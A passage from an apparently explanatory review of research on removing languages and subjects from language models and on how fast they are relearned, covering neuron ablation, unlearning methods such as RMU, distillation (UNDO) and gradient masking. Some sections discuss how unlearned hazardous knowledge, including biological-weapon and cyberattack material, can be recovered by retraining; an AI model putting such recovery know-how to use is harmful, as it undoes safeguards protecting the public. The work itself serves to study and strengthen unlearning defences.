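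The removal cut DistilBERT's F1 score for all types of name from 0.937 to 0.034, but two passes through about 15,000 training sentences brought it back to 0.915. The concept also reappeared in different parts of the model. Units that respond strongly to place names were most common in the last of DistilBERT's six layers before the removal, and in the fourth after retraining. One surviving unit originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and by the end of retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

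The shift between layers is weaker evidence than the example of that one unit. Lo and colleagues score units by their rank within the model, so after the top half is removed, some of the remaining units must take the top ranks even if they haven't changed.

The results for DistilGPT2 also raise doubts about whether the method found the right units. Removing the half of the units most associated with place names lowered the model's score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. After retraining, the model with the targeted units removed eventually scored 0.507, higher than before the removal, so part of its recovery came from the extra training.

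Relearning a language would be a different problem. Lo and colleagues removed half of all units, whereas Armstrong and colleagues switched off 2 percent of the feed-forward neurons. But labelling place names is a narrow task, and the retraining used correctly labelled examples. A language has thousands of words and constructions, many of them rare, and a model might regain the common ones long before the rest.

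*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models specialized in mathematics or programming. The researchers compared each feed-forward neuron's activity on the model's specialty with its activity on general questions and conversation, then deleted between 5 and 35 percent of the neurons, starting with those least tied to the specialty. They retrained the models with LoRA, which leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains small matrices added alongside them. The deleted neurons stay deleted during retraining, so any recovery has to come from the rest of the model.

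The table shows the results after deleting about 35 percent of the neurons, as percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Original | After deletion | After retraining | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 | 44% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 | 47% |
| Programming, 7B | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 | 59% |
| Programming, 1.5B | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 43% |

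All four models recovered about half of what they had lost after only two training passes through 7,000 to 7,500 examples. Some of the gain may come from fewer malformed answers rather than regained skill. After deletion, the smaller programming model got stuck repeating itself or failed to stop in 92 percent of its answers. Retraining reduced this to 1.5 percent.

These models had lost the neurons that mattered least for their specialty, whereas removing a language means switching off that language's own neurons. Siam and colleagues also tried deleting the neurons most tied to the specialty, which is closer to the language experiments. Performance in the specialty nearly collapsed when they deleted 5 percent and was gone at 10 percent, while performance on general questions and conversation suffered much less. However, they report retraining only the models that had lost the less relevant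 neurons. The experiment therefore shows that a damaged model can adapt, but it doesn't show that a model can rebuild a skill after losing the neurons most important to it.

### Tuning language neurons on 400 documents

If the neurons tied to a language can change, a few hundred documents may be enough to affect the model's performance. Zhao and colleagues trained only those neurons, about 0.1 percent of the weights in the base version of Mistral-7B, on Wikipedia articles in the language. They again counted rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons. The next table gives average scores on four tests covering mathematics, reading, common sense and summarization.

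| Language | Original | 400 documents, random neurons | 400 documents, language neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| English (average of the four tuned models) | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |

Training the language neurons raised scores by about 2 points on average, while training the same number of random neurons didn't help. German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian improved by 2.3 to 4.4 points, depending on the test. Training on 800 documents gave worse results than training on 400, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to overfitting to Wikipedia.

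The four tuned models' scores rose more in English than in the language of the training text, although this training included no English. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the languages have clearly separate neurons, but it could equally mean that some of the tuned neurons are used for every language. Tuning may also have improved something general, such as how the base model responds to test questions.

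Zhao and colleagues removed nothing before tuning, so training on 400 documents only had to adjust neurons that still had all their trained weights. After zeroing, training would have to rebuild those weights, which could take far more text. Still, the result suggests that these neurons might account for much of the early recovery if training is allowed to change the zeroed weights.

Mondal and colleagues had less success when they tried to transfer skills from one language to another. They changed neurons while the model ran, and they also tried training only the neurons for the training language, the test language, or both. They concluded that language-specific neurons don't help with such transfer. Their training data contained no task examples in the test language, so this result doesn't contradict the gains from training on Wikipedia text in that language.

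### The missing experiment

The number of samples a model needs to relearn French means little unless it is compared with the number needed by a model that had the same training except for French. A model that already knows Spanish and Italian might learn French quickly even if it had never seen French.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, made this kind of comparison with speech recognition models to simulate children who lose their first language after being adopted abroad. They trained a model on German speech, then on French until its German was hardly better than if it had ignored the audio. When they resumed German training, the model reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than models previously trained only on French. It also needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than models trained on English and then French, so most of the advantage came from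 the earlier German training.

The researchers trained the model on French instead of switching off neurons. That training could change every weight, yet some trace of German survived, mainly in the earliest layers. Replacing those layers with layers from a French-only model reduced the advantage more than replacing later ones did. Switching off one language's neurons leaves all other weights unchanged, so it should leave a much larger trace. The neurons LAPE selects in newer text models are also mostly in later layers, so removing them would leave the early layers almost intact.

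For text, researchers could train two small models from scratch with the same tokenizer and the same amount of text, but include French in only one. They would then zero the output weights of the French neurons in the model trained on French, and make two copies. In one copy the zeroed weights could change during further training, and in the other they would stay at zero. In a third copy, made from the original French model, they would zero random neurons instead. They would then train all of these models on the same new French text, mixed with text in the models' other languages to prevent the forgetting that ruined English in LLaMA-2. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) uses a similar setup to simulate recovery from brain damage. It freezes the damaged parts of a model and retrains the others on 20, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a set of dialogues.

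The result could be a single number, the savings:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{French tokens needed after removal}}{\text{French tokens needed by the model that never saw French}}$$

If the model without French needs 100 million tokens to reach a certain loss and the altered model needs 86 million, the savings are 0.14, about the same as in the speech experiment. If the altered model needs only one million, the savings are 0.99, and most of its French was probably still there.

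Researchers should calculate the savings at several levels of loss. A model with zeroed neurons can start out worse than one that never saw the language, because it may give high probability to wrong words, and fixing that takes little text. Researchers would learn more about rare words and grammar from the savings at a loss close to the original model's. Repeating the experiment with a language such as Korean that has no close relative in the training text would also help. With French, knowledge of Spanish could help even a model never trained on French learn it so fast that the savings would look small.

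The copy with its French neurons held at zero would be the most informative. If it relearned French almost as quickly as the copy whose neurons could change, most of what makes relearning fast would lie outside the selected neurons. If it needed as much text as the model that had never seen French, those neurons would have contained nearly everything the copy could have reused.

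## Can a language be removed so that it stays removed?

Zeroing neurons in an ordinary model leaves most of its weights intact, which may make the language easy to relearn. Two teams tried to remove a language more permanently from small models they trained themselves. Lee and colleagues tried to remove Korean after training, while Shilov and colleagues arranged the training so that Spanish would end up in a part of the network they could delete. Both teams controlled the training text, so they could compare their results with a model that had never seen the language.

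### Copying a model that never saw Korean

Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on two billion tokens of web text, half English and half Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages. If the copying succeeds, the bilingual model behaves as if it had never learned Korean, which is the most that changing its outputs could achieve.

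The training minimized a quantity called the KL divergence. If the English-only model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$ and the copy gives it $q_i$, the divergence at that position is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. If the English-only model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats. In the experiment, the divergence fell almost to zero.

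The researchers also trained a new network, with random starting weights, to copy the same predictions. This gave them three models that behaved almost identically. They trained each one on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training data. They tried ten learning rates and took the best Korean result at each checkpoint, as someone determined to restore the language would.

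The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model, whatever the learning rate. The copy that started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only model. Since all three began with nearly the same predictions, the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its weights. Copying had hidden its Korean without removing it. A high loss after an intervention therefore can't show that a language is gone, even if the loss matches that of a model never trained on the language.

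Some of the advantage may come from the table that stores a list of weights for each token. This table holds roughly 80 million of the model's 100 million parameters, because the model uses the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens. The bilingual model already had well-trained entries for Korean tokens, which the English-only model had barely used. But the table can't explain all of the advantage, because the researchers got the same result with arithmetic. A model trained to copy another model that lacked multiplication and division relearned both quickly. Both operations use the same digits as addition, so even a model that had only learned addition would have well-trained entries for them.

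### Distillation into a fresh network

A developer who wants to remove Korean normally has no Korean-free model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore made a substitute with unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress a skill. They tried three methods:

- Gradient difference raises the loss on Korean while lowering it on English.
- MaxEnt (maximizing entropy) pushes the predictions on Korean text towards equal probability for every token.
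- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the hidden states on Korean text in a random direction.

The table shows losses in nats. The researchers tried eight learning rates for each method. The figures for the first two methods come from the highest rate, and those for RMU come from the lowest.

| Method | English, before | English, after | Korean, before | Korean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
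| Gradient difference | 4.94 | 5.08 | 3.47 | 35.13 |
| MaxEnt | 4.94 | 4.99 | 3.47 | 12.38 |
| RMU | 4.94 | 5.46 | 3.47 | 7.27 |

A model that gave each of the 256,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 12.45 nats, so MaxEnt came very close to its goal. Gradient difference produced a loss of 35 nats, which is far worse than guessing. That model has learned to avoid the right tokens, which requires knowing something about them.

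All three unlearned models recovered Korean quickly with further training. The researchers then distilled each one, training a fresh network of the same size to copy its predictions on English and Korean text. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. The fresh networks relearned Korean much more slowly than the models they copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as the model trained only on English.

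Distillation works here because the fresh network receives only the teacher's predictions, not its weights. If the teacher gives every token nearly the same probability on Korean text, its predictions contain almost no information about Korean. Distillation works less well when the teacher's unlearning is incomplete. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8 percent of multiplication and division problems and the MaxEnt teacher 1.3 percent. The RMU teacher's student relearned these operations more easily than the MaxEnt teacher's student did.

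The main practical advantage is that the developer doesn't have to label all the training text. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01 percent of it, and the distillation step needed none.

### Damaging the weights part of the way

Training a fresh network costs about as much as training the original. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random starting weights, the damaged copy has the weights

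$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ controls the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with both set to 1 the result is a fresh network. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 0.1. If a weight is 0.05, the random value is 0.04 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the new weight is $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.04$, about 0.022. Most of the damage therefore comes from shrinking the weights, and the researchers found that shrinking alone could also work.

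The damaged copy then learns to imitate the undamaged unlearned model until it regains at least 95 percent of that model's performance on English, or until it has gone through the training text once. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the training needed for the repair. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while repairing the model at an $\alpha$ of 0.6 required about 35 percent of the original training text. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered text, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. Two other methods designed to resist relearning, SAM and RepNoise, were much less resistant over 500 steps.

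The compute saving may be smaller than it sounds, because the researchers measured it in training steps. At each step, the unlearned model also has to process the text so that the damaged copy can imitate it. By the usual estimate, this adds about a third to the compute per step when both models are the same size. The total would then be 80 to 107 percent of the compute needed for retraining, and the main saving would be in labelling.

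UNDO was also harder to apply to a larger model. The researchers used it on Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google had trained this model on two trillion tokens, but the researchers could train on only 300 million for the repair, or 0.015 percent as many. The method slowed relearning, but even at an $\alpha$ of 0.25, the model's score on MMLU, the general English exam, fell from 55 to 49 percent. At 0.6, the value they used to compare methods on Korean, it fell to 25 percent, no better than guessing. They expect a developer with the full training data to do better, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

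Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, suspects in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that no method using little compute can permanently remove a skill from a finished model. He reasons that the same weights support many skills, so removing one means rebuilding much of the network. The copying experiment is strong evidence against methods that only adjust a model's outputs, but weaker evidence about languages because they, unlike school subjects, have many neurons of their own. UNDO damages every weight by the same proportion. Damaging mainly the Korean neurons before distillation might give similar resistance with much less repair.

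### Steering Spanish into a reserved part

Shilov and colleagues chose before training which parts of the model should hold Spanish, so they didn't have to search for Spanish neurons afterward. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, with 466 million tokens in English and 718 million in a Spanish translation. In each of the model's 12 layers, they reserved 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads (parallel units that each combine information from earlier tokens in a different way) for Spanish, or about 3 percent of each.

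Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently during training:

| Text | Parts of the network in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled English (a quarter of the English) | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled text | All | All |

When the model trains on a Spanish story, the whole network makes predictions, and the training program computes gradients for all the weights as usual. Just before the update, the program sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero, so the story can't change them. The reserved part can still use what the rest of the network has learned from English, such as how stories develop, so it mainly has to learn what is particular to Spanish.

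When the training text is labelled as English, the program sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its predictions. The rest of the network learns to work without them, so deleting them later does little harm to English. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently. When all the Spanish text had been labelled correctly, the model then predicted Spanish almost as badly as one trained only on English.

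The method is a variant of gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their version blocks gradients as they pass back through the network, which also changes the updates to the reserved weights. It also lets the unwanted text update some of the other weights. In the new experiments, their version removed less Spanish and preserved less English than the new method.

The separation isn't complete, because training on Spanish stories also updates the table of token weights, which has about 26 million weights, or 40 percent of the model. The researchers allowed this because Spanish uses many tokens that the English stories don't. They kept the table after deleting the reserved part, so the finished model still has trained entries for Spanish tokens. Those entries might help it relearn Spanish, but the researchers didn't test this.

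### Separating lost knowledge from low probability

Before measuring the loss, Shilov and colleagues calibrate each model with the correction to its output scores mentioned earlier. They add a number $b_i$ to the model's output score $z_i$ for each token, so its probability becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

Each of the 50,257 tokens has one such number, which stays the same wherever the token appears. The researchers train these numbers to minimize the loss on Spanish plus 100 times the loss on English, so that the correction can't improve Spanish while making English much worse.

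Suppose the next word in a Spanish story is *perro* (dog), and the altered model gives it a probability of 0.0001. It gives *gato* (cat) 0.00002 and almost all the rest to English words. The loss on *perro* is 9.2 nats, which suggests that the model has lost its Spanish entirely. Adding 8 to the scores of both Spanish words raises the probability of *perro* to about 0.22 and lowers the loss to 1.5 nats. This correction doesn't change the ratio between the two words. The model already rated *perro* five times as likely as *gato*, which it would not have done if it had lost its Spanish.

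The correction is the same in every context, so it can't undo suppression that depends on context, and a calibrated loss may still make the removal look more complete than it is. The correction can also give a model information about how common each Spanish token is, even if the model was never trained on Spanish. The researchers calibrate all the models the same way, which keeps the comparison fair.

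### When some of the Spanish has no label

Data filtering, the simplest alternative to masking, leaves the unwanted text out of training. It works very well when the labels are perfect, but the model learns from any text that the filter misses. To compare the two approaches, Shilov and colleagues left some Spanish stories unlabelled and measured how much of the model's Spanish ability remained after they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish.

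They express the result as leakage. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find out what loss each amount produces. They then looked up the amount that gives the same loss on Spanish as the masked model:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw}}$$

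When a fifth of the Spanish had no label, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its loss after deletion matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage is therefore about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because every token the filter misses counts in full. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was consistently higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters.

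Leakage is low, apparently because learning from Spanish tends to concentrate in the reserved part even without labels. Once the neurons there respond to Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story activates them strongly, and the update to a neuron's output weights grows with its activity. When the researchers measured the gradients, they found that Spanish stories produced larger updates in the reserved part than elsewhere, relative to the size of the weights. But the remaining weights also received updates from Spanish that were only slightly smaller than those from English, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up there.

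The leakage figures are probably too low, because the researchers calculated them without calibration. If deletion pushes the probability of Spanish tokens artificially low, the masked model appears to have learned from fewer tokens than it did. Leakage also measures only the model's predictions. The Korean experiment showed that a model can predict a language as badly as one that never saw it and still relearn it much faster, so low leakage doesn't show that Spanish would stay removed.

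### Relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues did measure relearning, but of biology rather than Spanish. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved part of the model for biology articles, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science (strict filtering). They also applied RMU, an unlearning method, to an ordinary model.

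They then trained all four models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model had.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, masking worked as well as leaving out biology and all related subjects. The ordinary model had seen about 137 million biology tokens in training, so the masked model needed two thirds as many to catch up. If we treat the strictly filtered model as one that never saw biology, the savings described earlier are zero for masking and 0.86 for RMU.

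The test may have favored masking, because the masked model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general topics, and a weaker model might relearn any subject more slowly. The researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models started with about the same loss on general topics. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of its knowledge of biology was only hidden.

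The result may not carry over to Spanish. Labelled biology articles could not change the table of token weights in the biology experiment, but Spanish stories could change that table in the masked Spanish model. The Spanish model might therefore relearn the language faster than the biology result suggests. Training it and the English-only model on the same new Spanish stories would test this.

### The cost to everything else

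Masking makes training less efficient. In the language experiment with 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model finished with about the same loss on English as the filtered model had after 80 percent of its training. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues estimate that an ordinary model could match the masked one on general topics with 5 to 6 percent less compute. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the figure is 38 percent for masking, compared with 7 percent for weak filtering and 67 percent for strict filtering.

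The model also learns the reserved subject poorly. Before deletion, an ordinary model could match its performance on biology with 85 percent less compute. Enlarging the reserved part and letting biology articles change more of the other weights reduced that figure to 30 percent, but the model then kept more of its biology knowledge after deletion. This tradeoff matters to a developer who wants to offer one version with the subject and one without.

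The models in these experiments are also very different from the ones people use. Children's stories have a small vocabulary and simple grammar, and the researchers describe their results as a proof of concept. Before training starts, the developer has to choose which language to remove, so the method can't remove a language that an existing model knows.

### Tests on larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested a related method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), using models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each feed-forward layer for every subject they might want to remove. Text on a subject always trained that subject's modules. General text sometimes trained a random subject's modules, so that the rest of the model learned to work with or without them. Deleting a subject's modules after training removed the subject.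 They tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, but no human language.

They report performance as a compute ratio, where 0.6 means that the model's loss matches an ordinary model's after 60 percent of its training. When all the text had labels, their method roughly matched data filtering on both removed and retained subjects. When half the text had no labels, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with their method and 0.85 with filtering. This result, from a much larger experiment, agrees with the low leakage in the Spanish experiment.

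Roland and colleagues also found that larger models resisted relearning better, but the test became easier to pass as the models grew. They always used about half a million tokens to restore a subject, while the original training text grew with the model. If every model was trained on 20 tokens of general text per parameter, as the 800-million-parameter one was, half a million tokens would be about a fifth of the smallest model's original text on each subject, but only 0.2 percent of the largest model's. They also trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. Their results show that the method still works at five billion parameters, but not that a determined person would find it harder to restore a subject in a model of that size.

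*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective gradient masking to a model that has already learned the dangerous material. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router selects a few of many feed-forward blocks, or experts, for each token. Dangerous text updates only a set of removable experts, while general text trains the original experts to work without them. The original experts are meant to lose their dangerous knowledge gradually. This would avoid training from scratch, but attention and the table of token weights stay frozen, so if the method were used to remove a language, whatever those parts had learned about it would remain in the model after the removable experts were deleted.
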